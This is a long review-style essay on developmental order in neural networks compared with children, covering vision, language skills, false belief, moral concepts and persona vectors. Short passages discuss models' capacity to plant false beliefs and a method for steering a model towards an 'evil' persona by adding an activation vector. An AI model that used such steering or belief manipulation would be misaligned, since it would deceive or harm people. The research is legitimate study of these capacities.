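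These results don't show that children learn from broad categories in this way. The most successful labels came from networks that had already learned much finer distinctions, and infants have no such source of labels. Mehta and Bonner also compared only fully trained networks with adults. Networks trained on 1,000 categories resemble adults too, so different ways of learning can lead to similar results. Judgments about 1,854 kinds of object depend heavily on broad groups such as animals, food and vehicles, so a network could match many of them without being good at telling cats from dogs. A developmental test would have to follow networks as they moved from broad labels to narrow ones and compare their mistakes with children's.

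### Starting with blurred vision

Newborns see a blurred world with little colour or contrast. Training networks on similar images could change what they learn first, and one way to test this is to measure their preference for shape over texture. When a picture shows an airplane with the texture of elephant skin, people usually call it an airplane, while most networks classify it by its texture.

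Shape is also easier than size for children to learn from. Qiu and Leong (2026), in *Feature, Alignment, and Supervision in Category Learning*, taught 24 children aged five to seven and a convolutional network the same invented categories. With only one labelled pair and examples that were easy to compare, the children scored 100 percent on categories defined by shape and 69 percent on those defined by size. The network scored 53 percent on shape and 91 percent on size. These figures show which categories are easier to learn, but not which a learner acquires first.

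In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) gradually improved the sharpness, contrast and colour of a network's training images, following measurements of human vision from birth to age 25. A version trained this way on about 280,000 images based 82 percent of its decisions on shape, compared with 32 percent under ordinary training. The figure is about 90 percent for four-year-olds and 96 percent for adults. Contrast mattered most. Changing it alone brought the network's share to 73 percent, while changing only sharpness brought it to 41 percent.

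The network already preferred shape strongly at a simulated age of about 20 months, and children do so by around two years. This agreement in age is weak evidence, because the researchers chose how many months each training pass represented and tried values from one to eight. Their control experiment is more informative. When they used the same levels of image quality in random order, the preference for shape was weaker, especially later in training. The order of the images therefore affected the result, unlike the order of the scenes in the head-camera study.

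Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, found that a similar start also helps networks that learn without labels. For the first 30 percent of training, they used images that gradually became sharper and more colourful, then switched to ordinary training. These networks were better at recognising objects and judging depth than networks with ordinary training throughout. The researchers also report that sensitivity to depth appears early in networks given the infant-like images.

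Some visual organisation can develop from even simpler input. In *Transformers self-organize like newborn visual systems when trained in prenatal worlds*, Pandey and Wood (2026) trained transformers on simulated retinal waves, the spontaneous activity that spreads across the eye before birth. The first layers became sensitive to edges and deeper layers to shapes, as in newborns' visual systems. This finding concerns the layers' positions in the network, so it does not show that the network learned edges before shapes.

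Infant-like visual input can therefore change which features a network ends up relying on and how early it prefers shape to texture. It is still unclear whether such input also changes the order in which networks learn categories. Blur removes fine details such as whiskers before it removes an animal's outline, so it should delay learning to tell cats from dogs more than learning to tell animals from vehicles. Researchers could test this by training networks on sharp and blurred versions of the same photographs and recording when each network first makes each distinction.

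## How consistent the order is across language models

Evanson and colleagues trained GPT-2 models that learned grammatical skills in similar orders, but the models all had the same design and learned from the same texts. If language models in general share this order, it should also hold across models that differ in size, design and training text.

### Ninety-one tasks in ten models

In *What Do Language Models Learn and When?*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) compared ten models from four families, with between 410 million and 13 billion weights, to test what they call the implicit curriculum hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, different models learn skills in much the same order, and learn simple skills before the skills that combine them, even though nobody arranged the training data to produce this order.

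They gave 91 tasks to about 20 checkpoints of each model, covering up to the first trillion tokens of training. Fifty-three tasks were simple, such as turning "run" into "running" or naming a country's capital. The other 38 were composite tasks that chained simple ones together, such as turning "run" into "RUNNING", or translating "hola" into English and spelling the result backwards. Only exact answers counted as correct.

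The models first learned to copy a string of letters. Simple changes to letters, such as writing "b" as "B", also came early, as did finding a fact in a short passage and working out who a pronoun refers to. Word forms, logic, world knowledge and translation mostly came next. Multistep arithmetic, harder reasoning and many of the composite tasks came last, if the models learned them at all.

In the main comparison, a model counted as having acquired a task at the first checkpoint where it got more than 80 percent of the answers right. Rank correlations between the orders in which pairs of models acquired the tasks ranged from 0.64 to 0.93 and averaged 0.81. Size seemed to matter at least as much as family. The order for the smallest OLMo-2 model, with 1 billion weights, correlated more strongly with that of a Pythia model of similar size (0.92) than with that of the 13-billion-weight OLMo-2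 (0.72). Amber and Crystal were the same size, but Amber's training data was oriented towards ordinary language and Crystal's towards computer code. Their orders correlated at 0.87, which is some evidence that the order stays similar when the training data changes, though Crystal's data presumably still contained a great deal of ordinary English.

### Why the definition of onset matters

The strong agreement depends on using a fixed threshold. Liu and colleagues also tried a relative threshold, where a skill counts as acquired once the model reaches a certain fraction of its own best score. The table shows the results for nine of the models.

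| A model has learned a task when it reaches | Average correlation | Range |
|---|---|---|
| 50 percent accuracy | 0.86 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| 80 percent accuracy at three checkpoints in a row | 0.79 | 0.60 to 0.96 |
| half of its own best score | 0.53 | 0.09 to 0.87 |
| 80 percent of its own best score | 0.50 | 0.08 to 0.77 |

Liu and colleagues blame the relative threshold, which, as in Evanson's study, is easy to pass when the final score is low. A model that gets at most 10 percent of translations right reaches half of its best score at 5 percent, while one that ends at 90 percent has to reach 45. The researchers suggest that models become able to do the tasks in the same order, and that a fixed threshold captures this order better.

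But a fixed threshold can also exaggerate agreement. The researchers ranked all the tasks on which a model never reached the threshold as tied for last. If two models failed the same 30 of 90 tasks and learned the other 60 in unrelated orders, their rankings would still correlate at about 0.69, because both would put the same 30 tasks last. Part of the reported agreement may therefore come from models failing the same tasks, rather than from learning the rest in a similar order. A relative threshold removes most of these ties, which could be another reason for the lower correlations.

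Evanson's GPT-2 models agreed fairly well even with a relative threshold, perhaps because models of the same size reach similar final scores. A fairer test for models of different sizes would compare only the tasks both models eventually do well. The best definition also depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know when a model will be able to translate needs a fixed threshold, whereas someone studying how learning unfolds may care about improvements too small to be useful.

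### Do components come before combinations?

A composite task should emerge no earlier than its components. This was true in 54 of the 76 cases that Liu and colleagues counted. In 19 cases the composite task emerged before one of its components, and in 3 before both.

All three of these complete reversals involved giving the first letter of something. The wording of the tests may explain the reversals. The simple task used inputs such as "the cat went up the tree", while the composite ones used single words, such as "afghanistan", so the composite version could be easier for a model even though it required an extra step.

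The 54 successes are also weaker evidence than they seem. If a model performs each of two steps correctly 85 percent of the time, and its errors are independent, it will get both right only 72 percent of the time. It passes the 80 percent threshold on each component but not on the composite task. So a model can reach the threshold later on the composite task simply because there are more chances to make a mistake, even if learning the components did not help it learn the composite task.

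Some composite tasks could hardly have broken the rule by being learned before their components. Fourteen of the 38 involve spelling a word backwards, and accuracy on such tasks usually stayed at zero throughout training.

### Predicting a learning curve from a model's internal activity

Liu and colleagues then tried to reconstruct a model's learning curve for a composite task without using the model's scores on that task. They used function vectors, which are lists of numbers that summarise what a model does internally when it performs a task. To get one, they gave the model prompts for the task, recorded its internal activity just before it answered, and averaged that activity over the prompts it answered correctly.

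They measured the similarity between two tasks as

similarity = e^(−d²/2σ²)

where d is the distance between their function vectors and σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. A standard statistical method, kernel ridge regression, converts these similarities into a weight for each of the other tasks. The predicted accuracy at time t is then

â(t) = w₁a₁(t) + w₂a₂(t) + …

Here a₁(t) is the model's measured accuracy on the first of the other tasks at time t, and w₁ is the weight for that task. These task weights stay the same throughout training, so the predicted curve is a fixed mixture of the other tasks' curves.

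The researchers left out each of 26 composite tasks in turn and predicted its curve from the rest. The average R² was between 0.68 and 0.84, depending on the model. R² is the squared correlation between the predicted and actual curves, so 1 would mean that they rise and fall in perfect proportion. For translating French into English capitals, R² was 0.99 in one model, and the prediction was off by 1.7 percentage points on average. For translating English into French capitals, R² was 0.51.

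To use the method, researchers must have already measured the same model's learning curves on the other tasks over the whole period. They also need correct answers to the task they are predicting, so the model must already be able to do it at least some of the time. The method therefore reconstructs a curve after the fact, rather than forecasting when a model in training will acquire a skill it lacks.

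Much of the predictions' accuracy also comes from similar composite tasks. When Liu and colleagues used only simple tasks, the average error rose from about 11 to 24 percentage points, although R² fell only slightly. Because R² ignores the height of a curve, a prediction can have the right shape but still be wrong about how well the model does. With all the tasks available, a closely related task, such as translating Spanish into English capitals, can supply the height for the French version. Most learning curves rise, so even an average of the other curves might get a respectable R². Comparing the predictions with that average would show how much the function vectors add.

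### Shared phases in what models predict

A simpler regularity holds across more kinds of network. Michaelov, Levy and Bergen (2025), in *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale*, studied 1,418 checkpoints of models with 14 million to 12 billion weights. The models included transformers and two other designs, Mamba and RWKV, which carry information about earlier words forward in a running memory.

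They compared the models' predictions with those of n-gram models, which count how often sequences of n words occur in a text. A 1-gram model uses only how common each word is, while a 5-gram model predicts a word from the four before it. They also measured how similar each word's meaning was to that of the words before it.

All the models went through the same three phases. First, their predictions came to follow overall word frequency, and similarity of meaning began to matter at about the same time. Then the influence of frequency fell while that of five-word sequences rose. Finally, both began to level off. At the peak of the frequency phase, the three measures together explained 86 to 98 percent of the variation in the probabilities the models gave to words. This share did not later fall below half, even in the largest models.

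Chang and Bergen had already found that a few networks first rely on word frequency and later use wider context. Michaelov and colleagues show that this progression isn't due to the transformer design or to one particular set of texts. They suggest that learning to predict the next word may cause models to go through these phases. But they trained their own Mamba and RWKV models, which had at most 169 million weights, on about 2 billion tokens of text, so larger versions could behave differently.

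The timing was less consistent than the sequence. Larger Pythia models generally entered each phase earlier than smaller ones, but the larger of two GPT-2 models entered them later. The phases are also very broad, so two models could both move from relying on word frequency to relying on five-word sequences and still learn translation and arithmetic in opposite orders.

### Different runs of the same model

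Models can also differ because of their random starting weights and the order in which the training text is shuffled. Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025), in *PolyPythias*, trained nine new versions of each of five Pythia models, the largest with 410 million weights, for a total of ten runs of each size including the originals. They trained probes for seven kinds of information, including parts of speech, sentence structure and sentiment. The probes' scores began to improve around step 1,000, or 2 billion tokens, and mostly levelled off by step 10,000, or 20 billion tokens. The pattern was much the same across sizes and runs.

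Individual answers varied much more between runs. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 if two models agree only as often as chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. By the end of training, κ was about 0.5. On questions with four equally popular answers, that would mean two models gave the same answer 62.5 percent of the time. Agreement was higher around step 1,000, at about 0.7, probably because the models all started by choosing the same wrong answers. So runs can pass through the same phases and reach similar scores while getting different questions right.

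In two of the 50 runs, both at the largest model size, the loss suddenly jumped and accuracy dropped. Statistics of these runs' weights had begun to differ from those of the other runs well before their accuracy dropped. But the researchers needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps to predict a run's final performance reliably from these statistics.

Liu and colleagues tested the 91 tasks on checkpoints roughly 20 billion tokens or more apart. In the Pythia runs, most of the linguistic information that the probes tested for appeared within the first 20 billion tokens. The order from copying to multistep arithmetic is therefore weak evidence of the order in which models learn basic grammar.

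### The order of features inside a model

Researchers can also look for the order in a model's internal activity, without choosing the skills in advance. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*, used a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activity of many checkpoints into a shared set of features. Each feature responds to a particular pattern in the text, such as plural nouns. The researchers could then track the strength of each feature across 32 checkpoints of two Pythia models.

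Most of the features that developed during training began to form around step 1,000. Before that, the models mainly learned how often single words and pairs of words occur. Features that respond to the preceding word appeared between about steps 1,000 and 5,000. Most of the features that respond to repeated sequences or depend on the wider context appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000. In sentences such as "The teachers near the desk are", features for plural nouns appeared before features that mark the phrase between the subject and the verb.

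However, a feature's complexity only weakly predicts when it will develop. Ge and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate the complexity of 100 features on a scale from 1 to 5. The ratings had a correlation of only 0.31 with the training step at which the features were strongest, so they explained about 10 percent of the variation. Since both models they studied came from the Pythia family, the study cannot show whether other families develop features in the same order.

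*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) reports that early features responding to particular words give way to more abstract ones, such as a feature for nouns formed from verbs. The shift continues after accuracy on the grammar tests levels off. This order seems to conflict with Jian and Manning's finding that GPT-2 separated groups of verbs before individual verbs, but the two measures can give different results. A model may predict the same words after "give" and "sell" because it has learned little about either, without having a single feature that represents verbs of giving.

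### Does arranging the data change the order?

All these models were trained on text in a more or less random order. Parents and teachers often start with simple things, and researchers have long wondered whether networks would also benefit from starting with simple examples.

In *Learning and development in neural networks*, Elman (1993) trained a small network to predict the next word in artificial sentences such as "boys who chase dogs see girls". The network failed when it received the full language from the start, but succeeded when Elman divided the training into five stages, beginning with 10,000 simple sentences and raising the share of complex ones by 25 percentage points at each stage.

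Elman pointed out that children hear complex sentences from the beginning, so in a second experiment he kept the language the same and changed the network's memory. At first, he erased the network's record of earlier words after every three or four words. He then lengthened this span in steps and finally removed the limit. The network again learned the language, although the first stage took 12 passes through the sentences instead of 5. Elman concluded that a young child's limited memory might help the child learn grammar, because it filters out sentences that are still too complicated.

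Rohde and Plaut (1997), in *Simple Recurrent Networks and Natural Language*, could not reproduce the benefit. They used similar networks but added rules about meaning, such as that only people could walk a dog. In 240 training runs across six versions of the language, starting with simple sentences never gave better average results than starting with the full language. The disadvantage grew as more of the relative clauses followed the rules about meaning, which made the language more like English. In a longer study, *Language acquisition in the absence of explicit negative evidence* (Rohde and Plaut, 1999), they found that limited memory was unnecessary too.

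Training settings may explain the conflict. Elman's network started with weights between −0.001 and 0.001, while Rohde and Plaut used weights between −1 and 1. In deep linear networks, very small starting weights delay the first improvement. If the same applies here, Elman's first network may have needed larger weights or more training rather than simpler sentences.

More recent attempts to order the training text for language models have also brought little benefit. The BabyLM Challenge is a competition to train models on no more text than a child might encounter. Many entries in 2023 arranged the text from easy to difficult, but the organisers reported that most of these attempts failed and a few brought modest improvements. In 2024, Steven Feng, Noah Goodman and Michael Frank trained models on recordings of speech to children, arranged by the child's age. The models did about as well when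 the order was reversed or random.

These experiments mostly measured the models' final performance, so they do not show whether the models learned things in a different order. Rohde and Plaut argued that networks learn simple patterns before complex ones even when they are trained on the full language from the start. If so, starting with simple sentences would add little to final performance, because the network would learn the simple patterns first anyway.

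The order of the training data can certainly change the order of learning in extreme cases, because a network cannot learn relative clauses before any appear in its data. Random shuffling, as in the Pythia runs, does not test the effect of data order, because every stage of training still contains roughly the same mixture. A proper test would train networks on the same texts sorted in opposite ways and record when each skill appears.

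### Do children agree with one another?

Wordbank, a public database of parents' vocabulary reports, offers the best comparison. In 2019, Mika Braginsky, Frank and colleagues used it to study around 400 words in each of ten languages, with reports on more than 32,000 children. Properties such as a word's frequency and concreteness had broadly similar effects across the languages on how early children learned it. This does not mean that children learn translations of the same words in an identical order.

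Ages of acquisition also hide differences between children. Suppose half of 18-month-olds say "ball" and 30 percent say "cup", and that knowing one word doesn't change the chance of knowing the other. Then 35 percent say only "ball" and 15 percent say only "cup". Among the children who say exactly one of the two, three in ten learned "cup", the supposedly later word, first. But the correlations between language models are calculated from the sequences of individual models. To compare children in the same way, researchers would have to follow each child closely enough to see which word came first.

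Even perfect agreement among models would not show that children learn words in the same order. The order in which Chang and Bergen's networks learned words depended far more on word frequency than children's did. Such networks will agree with one another whenever the same words are common in their training texts, whether or not children learn those words early.

Liu and colleagues found that their models could generally change a letter from lower case to upper case before they could turn "run" into "running", whereas English-speaking children say "running" years before they can read. The comparison is a little unfair, because the models had to produce the form on demand in a written test, and children use it in conversation. But letters are part of a language model's input from the start, while a child learns to talk without them.

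## When models acquire concepts of belief, morality and character

Some concepts bear directly on AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as intended. A model can hardly set out to deceive someone, for example, unless it can represent what that person believes. Whether it avoids harm depends partly on whether it can tell harmful acts from harmless ones. Several studies from 2026 tried to find when language models acquire such concepts during training. Psychologists have measured when children come to understand beliefs, but much less comparable evidence exists for morality and character.

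### How children come to understand beliefs

In 2004, Henry Wellman and David Liu published a scale of five tasks that measure a child's theory of mind. *Measurement of Cognition for the National Children's Study* lists the steps in the order in which American preschoolers usually master them:

- diverse desires: two people can want different things
- diverse beliefs: two people can believe different things about the same situation
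- knowledge access: someone may not know a fact because they had no way to find it out
- false belief: someone can believe something that is untrue
- hidden emotion: someone can feel one way and look another

Children understand at about 18 months that other people may want different things, according to *The contributions of language and inhibitory control to false belief reasoning*. They usually understand at four or five that people can believe something false, and later still that people can hide their emotions. The order in between may vary, since Chinese children may understand that someone who hasn't seen something may not know about it before they understand that people can hold different beliefs. Similarly, children often talk about what people want or like at two or three, but rarely about what people think or know until four or five.

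*Desires and beliefs* describes the early steps as helping children with the later ones, but psychologists have not settled whether any early step is necessary for a later one. Deep linear networks learn distinctions in a strict order even though learning one is not necessary for learning the next.

### False beliefs during training

In a standard false-belief task, a child sees someone put an object away and leave. A second person then moves the object, and the child has to say where the first person will look for it. Rivière, Jones and Trott (2026), in *Developmental Trajectories of Situation Modeling and Mentalizing in Transformer Language Models*, gave language models a written version with 192 passages based on 12 templates. In one passage, David stores wine in the garage and goes out, and while he is away, Marta moves the wine to the fridge. The passage ends with either "David thinks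 the wine is in the" or "David goes to get the wine from the", and a model is right if it gives "garage" a higher probability than "fridge". In the true-belief version, David watches Marta move the wine, so the right answer is "fridge".

The researchers tested checkpoints of four Pythia models, trained on about 300 billion tokens, and three OLMo-2 models from the Allen Institute for AI, trained on 3.9 to 5 trillion tokens. All the Pythia models stayed at chance, even the largest, with 12 billion weights, and so did the smallest OLMo-2 model, with 1 billion. The OLMo-2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights improved, but only late in pretraining, the first phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The ability seems to require both a large model and a lot of text, although the two families also learned from different texts.

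Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026) also studied OLMo-2 in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*. It performed above chance on false-belief tasks after 12.5 percent of its training data, about 25 times as much as it had needed for syntax. Depending on the OLMo-2 model, that is nearly 500 billion tokens or more, which exceeds Pythia's entire training. Children follow the same order, speaking in sentences well before they pass false-belief tasks. With only two skills, however, a random order would match theirs half the time.

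Accuracy on false-belief passages alone can mislead. A model that always predicted the wine's first location would get every false-belief passage right and every true-belief passage wrong. If a model's choices do not depend on whether David saw the move, its accuracies on the two versions add up to 100 percent. A higher total suggests the model takes into account what David saw. The table applies this check to three of the models, using their average accuracy over all the pretraining checkpoints Rivière and colleagues tested.

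| Model and wording | False belief (%) | True belief (%) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-2 13B, with "thinks" | 67.5 | 50.3 | 117.8 |
| OLMo-2 13B, without "thinks" | 29.5 | 78.1 | 107.6 |
| OLMo-2 7B, with "thinks" | 61.8 | 53.8 | 115.6 |
| OLMo-2 7B, without "thinks" | 28.4 | 68.6 | 97.0 |
| Pythia 12B, with "thinks" | 39.9 | 60.2 | 100.1 |
| Pythia 12B, without "thinks" | 28.8 | 68.1 | 96.9 |

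The larger OLMo-2 models respond weakly to what David saw, and the word "thinks" has a bigger effect. In the 13B model, it raised accuracy on false beliefs by 38 percentage points and lowered accuracy on true beliefs by 28, so it mostly pushed the model towards the first location whether or not David knew about the move. This may be because writers often say that someone "thinks" something when the person is wrong.

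Near the end of pretraining, the 13B model suddenly got worse at true-belief passages with "thinks" and better at false-belief passages without it, where it was slightly above chance by the final checkpoint. A general shift towards choosing the first location would produce the same pattern, so the sudden improvement may not mark when the model began to understand false beliefs. Kouwenhoven and colleagues found a similar trade-off between models, with small ones doing worse on false beliefs and larger ones doing worse on true beliefs.

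To work out where David will look, a reader needs to know where the wine was and who moved it. So Rivière and colleagues asked the models four factual questions about each passage. The 13B model learned to report where the object started, where it ended up and who moved it. Its accuracy on these questions generally rose earlier than its accuracy on false beliefs, and ended higher. One would expect this order if understanding a situation helps a learner understand beliefs about it.

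But the model never learned to identify who had first put the object away. It kept choosing Marta over David, even though it could often predict that David would look in the original location. It also favoured the garage after "Marta thinks the wine is in the", although Marta had moved the wine to the fridge herself. It was more likely to give the original location for Marta when David held a false belief, as if it had mixed up the two people. The order is plausible, but the model did not coherently track who knew what.

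After pretraining, developers use post-training to turn the text predictor into an assistant, usually by training it first on examples of good answers and then on people's preferences between answers. Post-training made the 13B model considerably better at false-belief passages that didn't contain the word "thinks", but the word still led to wrong answers in true-belief passages.

*Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) argues that researchers often confuse whether a model gives the same answers as people with whether it reaches them by the same computations. The paper compares this to the mirror test, in which an animal shows that it recognises itself by touching a red dot on its own forehead. An engineer could program a robot to touch its forehead whenever it sees a red dot, and the robot would pass without recognising itself. A false-belief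 test shows when a model starts giving the right answers, and changing the test's wording, as Rivière and colleagues did, gives some idea of how the model produces them.

### Finished models that fail the early steps

*CogToM* (Tong, Yue and colleagues, 2026) tested 22 fully trained models on 46 tasks, most of them adapted from psychology, with 8,513 multiple-choice items in Chinese and English. It ordered six of the tasks by the age at which children pass them. The earliest is about understanding that someone else may like a food the child dislikes, and the latest is about hidden emotions. Qwen-7B-Chat, a small model from 2023, scored 5, 28, 52, 40, 68 and 71 percent on the six tasks, from earliest to latest. GPT-5.1, a leading model in late 2025, scored 96 percent on hidden emotions but only 62 percent on a task about whether people know something because they have seen it.

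Tong and colleagues call this a "developmental inversion". They suggest that models pick up emotional reasoning from the patterns of language but have trouble working out what people can see. This explanation is plausible, since people write a lot about feelings but seldom spell out who can see what. On tasks about what someone else perceives, the median score was only about 20 percent, although human annotators agreed on every answer. Luo and colleagues described a similar weakness in GPT-4o, which understood intentions better than how a scene looks from another position.

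However, the inversion depends heavily on which task represents each step. Children understand desire first, and the models averaged about 60 percent on the food task used for that step. They averaged about 95 percent on another desire task, in which people want several things. If Tong and colleagues had used that task instead, the models would have seemed to do well on the first step. Qwen's 5 percent is also far below the 25 percent expected from guessing, so something in the questions must have steered it towards a particular wrong answer. Like Wang and colleagues' test of Piaget's stages, CogToM shows which tasks are hard for finished models, but not which ones they learned first.

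Other recent tests confirm that larger models handle false beliefs well. *OmniToM* (2026) scores models on several aspects of characters' beliefs. On false-belief stories, GPT-5 scored between 86 and 90 percent on every aspect, while Gemma-3 27B, a smaller model from Google, scored only 48 percent on one of them.

*Theory of Mind and Persuasion Beyond Conversation* (2026) gave models the more practical task of planning actions to lead others to particular true or false beliefs, without talking them into it. GPT-5 completed about 80 percent of the tasks and did better than the human participants, but the context affected its results more than theirs. Some models tended to fail at planning when they had failed a related question about beliefs, but GPT-5 did not. Testing models only with questions may therefore give the wrong date for when they become able to influence what people believe.

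### Moral words and moral context

In *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves*, Reblitz-Richardson (2026) looked for moral concepts inside OLMo-2 1B. The study used 37 checkpoints, one for every 1,000 steps up to step 36,000, or about 76 billion tokens. At each checkpoint, Reblitz-Richardson trained probes to distinguish the two sentences in each pair, using four kinds of pairs. The onset was the first checkpoint at which the probes' average accuracy across the model's 16 layers reached 70 percent. The table also shows how well a simple classifier did when its only input was which words each sentence contained.

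| What the probe detects | Example of the difference | Onset (step) | Accuracy at step 36,000 (%) | Word-only classifier (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morally loaded words | "betrayed" or "greeted" the woman | 1,000 | 96 | 86 |
| Sentiment | "excellent" or "terrible" food | 2,000 | 98 | 80 |
| Moral context | lying to "protect" or to "humiliate" a brother | 5,000 | 77 | 63 |
| Syntax | handed "the finished report" or "finished the report" | 6,000 | 77 | 59 |

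The onset at step 1,000 in the first row shows when the model began to distinguish moral vocabulary, but does not show that it understood morality by then. The sentences in each pair differ in a single word, and "betrayed" is a more unusual word than "greeted". A probe can tell the sentences apart once the model represents words like "betray", "steal" and "cheat" differently from neutral verbs, even if the model represents nothing about why betrayal is wrong or whether it would be wrong in a particular case.

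The pairs about moral context are harder because the action stays the same. Lying to protect a younger brother differs morally from lying to humiliate him, and a judge who accepts a gift to free a prisoner does something different if the prisoner is guilty. The onset for these pairs was also less certain. Four ways of splitting the data into training and test pairs gave onsets between steps 4,000 and 7,000, a range that includes the onset for syntax.

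Reblitz-Richardson warns against reading too much into the order, because it matches how well the word-only classifier did on each kind of pair. The 70 percent threshold also affects the order. For moral words, 70 percent is less than halfway from guessing to the accuracy at step 36,000, while for moral context it is about three-quarters of the way, so the probes for moral context would have crossed the threshold later even if both had improved at the same relative pace. Syntax may also appear late partly because the probes used the model's activity averaged over all the words in a sentence, which discards much of the information about word order.

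Reblitz-Richardson therefore ran a stricter test using four types of pair about moral context, which varied the motive, the person affected, the consequence, or the roles of the people involved. Probes trained on three of the types had to classify the fourth, which shared almost no key words with the others. In the fully trained model, the probes were right 84.8 percent of the time, compared with 59.8 percent for the word-only classifier. In the early checkpoints, the probes' accuracy passed 70 percent by step 3,000 and levelled off at about 82 percent around step 9,000.

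This is better evidence that the model combines words into a moral meaning, but a probe could still carry over from one type of pair to another by detecting unpleasant words. "Humiliate", "hurt" and "guilty" have similar unpleasant associations. The word-only classifier treats them as unrelated, while a language model represents them as similar. Detecting unpleasant words would not work for every pair, since giving bread to a "hungry" stranger is the more moral act and "hungry" is not a pleasant word. A simple control would be to test whether a probe trained on the sentiment pairs, such as "excellent" and "terrible" food, could also sort the pairs about moral context.

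A probe's accuracy is also a poor measure of how firmly a model represents a distinction. To measure this, Reblitz-Richardson added random noise to the model's activity until the probes failed. He then trained three copies of the checkpoint from step 1,000, one on fables and fairy tales, one on statements such as "Stealing is wrong", and one on non-moral text by Darwin. Probes for moral words did about equally well on all three, with 74 or 75 percent accuracy. But noise disrupted them in 10 of the 16 layers of the copy trained on moral statements, compared with 6 or 7 layers in the others. Correcting for differences in the overall size of the activity shrank this gap by about two-thirds, leaving it barely distinguishable from zero. The remaining gap still suggests that a model can memorise moral statements without representing moral concepts more robustly.

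### Is morality one concept or several?

Moral foundations theory, which Jonathan Haidt and other psychologists developed, holds that people's moral judgements draw on several separate concerns, including care, fairness, liberty, loyalty, authority and sanctity. In the first study, probes for all six reached perfect accuracy within 3,000 steps. The small differences in timing depended on one or two test sentences, so they do not show, for example, that the model learned about care before loyalty.

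A follow-up, *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026), compared the probes' weights, which define directions in the model's internal activity. The cosine between two directions is 1 if they are identical and close to 0 if they are unrelated. In the fully trained OLMo-2 1B, the cosines between the six moral directions averaged about 0.26, compared with 0.013 for a matching set of six non-moral distinctions, such as tense and topic. The moral concerns were therefore mostly distinct but had something in common. Reblitz-Richardson leaves open whether that was morality or just the emotional charge of words like "betrayed".

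The average cosine rose from 0.06 before training to 0.18 at step 1,000 and 0.34 at step 5,000, then slowly fell to 0.29 by step 36,000. This looks a little like progressive differentiation, in which a general sense of moral wrongness forms first and the separate concerns move apart later. The decline is small, but it is better evidence of differentiation than the rise, because probes trained on an untrained model pick up mostly noise, so their directions are unrelated to begin with.

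According to moral foundations theory, care, fairness and liberty should form one group, and loyalty, authority and sanctity another. The follow-up found no sign of these groups. However, there are only ten ways to split six concerns into two groups of three, so even a perfect match would occur by chance one time in ten.

In *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026) compared seven larger models, with 7 to 70 billion weights, before and after post-training. For each of five concerns (the theory's original list, without liberty), they used short scenarios to find a direction in the model's activity, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled. Before post-training, the directions already separated the posts better than chance in all seven models, though only slightly in the weakest cases. Post-training strengthened some distinctions, such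 as care in Llama-3.1-8B, and weakened others, including all five in Qwen2.5-7B. Yu and colleagues conclude that models acquire these concepts during pretraining, but they did not test intermediate checkpoints, so they cannot say in what order.

### What children offer for comparison

Psychologists who follow Elliot Turiel distinguish moral rules from conventions. Hitting a classmate would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, whereas eating in class is wrong only if there is a rule against it. Yu and colleagues used breaches of social norms as a control because of this distinction. But different activity for the two does not show that a model can judge whether an act would still be wrong without the rule. Reblitz-Richardson's probes do not show when a model learns the distinction either, because the comparison sentences, such as "She greeted the woman", describe acts that break no rule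 of any kind.

Some psychologists have looked for moral evaluation much earlier in life. In a 2007 experiment described in *The case for social evaluation in preverbal infants* (Hamlin, 2015), infants aged 6 and 10 months watched a puppet try to climb a hill. One character pushed it up and another pushed it down, and most infants then reached for the helper. Critics replied that the climber bounced at the top of the hill, so the infants may have preferred the helper only because they associated it with bouncing.

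Others have had trouble reproducing the preference. Schlingloff, Csibra and Tatone (2020), in *Do 15-month-old infants prefer helpers?*, repeated the experiment with detailed advice from Hamlin, and 16 of their 32 infants chose the helper. In a similar study from 2011, 75 percent of nine-month-olds chose a puppet that helped another open a box. Salvadori, Blazsekova and colleagues (2015), in *Probing the Strength of Infants' Preference for Helpers over Hinderers*, tried twice to reproduce that result, without success.

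*Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* lists both of these studies as failed replications, along with a larger one that Lucca and colleagues coordinated across many laboratories through the ManyBabies consortium. The consortium has tested thousands of infants, and its review, *What 5000 babies can tell us about developing minds*, concludes that some findings about infants replicate well and others do not.

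Infants may still prefer helpers. *Eleven-Month-Old Infants Preferentially Look at Helpers* found this preference using a scene with a ball instead of a hill, and measured where infants looked rather than what they reached for. Looking may be the more sensitive measure. But the evidence is too mixed to say when infants begin to prefer helpers, or whether they do so before they understand other people's desires, so we can't use it to judge whether models acquire moral concepts early or late by human standards.

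### How to find a character trait in a model

A language model can write in the voice of a cruel character or a flattering one. In 2025, Runjin Chen and colleagues showed that such traits correspond to directions in a model's internal activity, which they called persona vectors. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues looked for these vectors in 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B. The four traits they chose were evil, sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), impoliteness and humor.

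To extract the vector for "evil", they gave the model a description of a man called Alex who wants to cause harm, followed by the start of a situation, such as Alex finding a neighbour's lost wallet. The model continued the text. They then did the same with a kind and ethical Alex. Another AI model scored how evil and how coherent each continuation was, and the researchers kept only those that were coherent and fitted the description. They averaged the activity in one layer over each set of continuations and subtracted:

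v = average activity for the evil Alex − average activity for the good Alex

To test the vector, they added it to the same layer while the model continued neutral situations:

new activity = old activity + c × μ × v/‖v‖

Here ‖v‖ is the length of the vector, μ is the typical size of the model's activity in that layer, and c sets the strength of the push. If the vector captures the trait, the push should make the continuations more evil. At the end of pretraining, it raised the average evil score from 1.5 to about 13 out of 100. The effect was larger, about 21 points, when the model continued a dialogue.

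### Evil early, humour late

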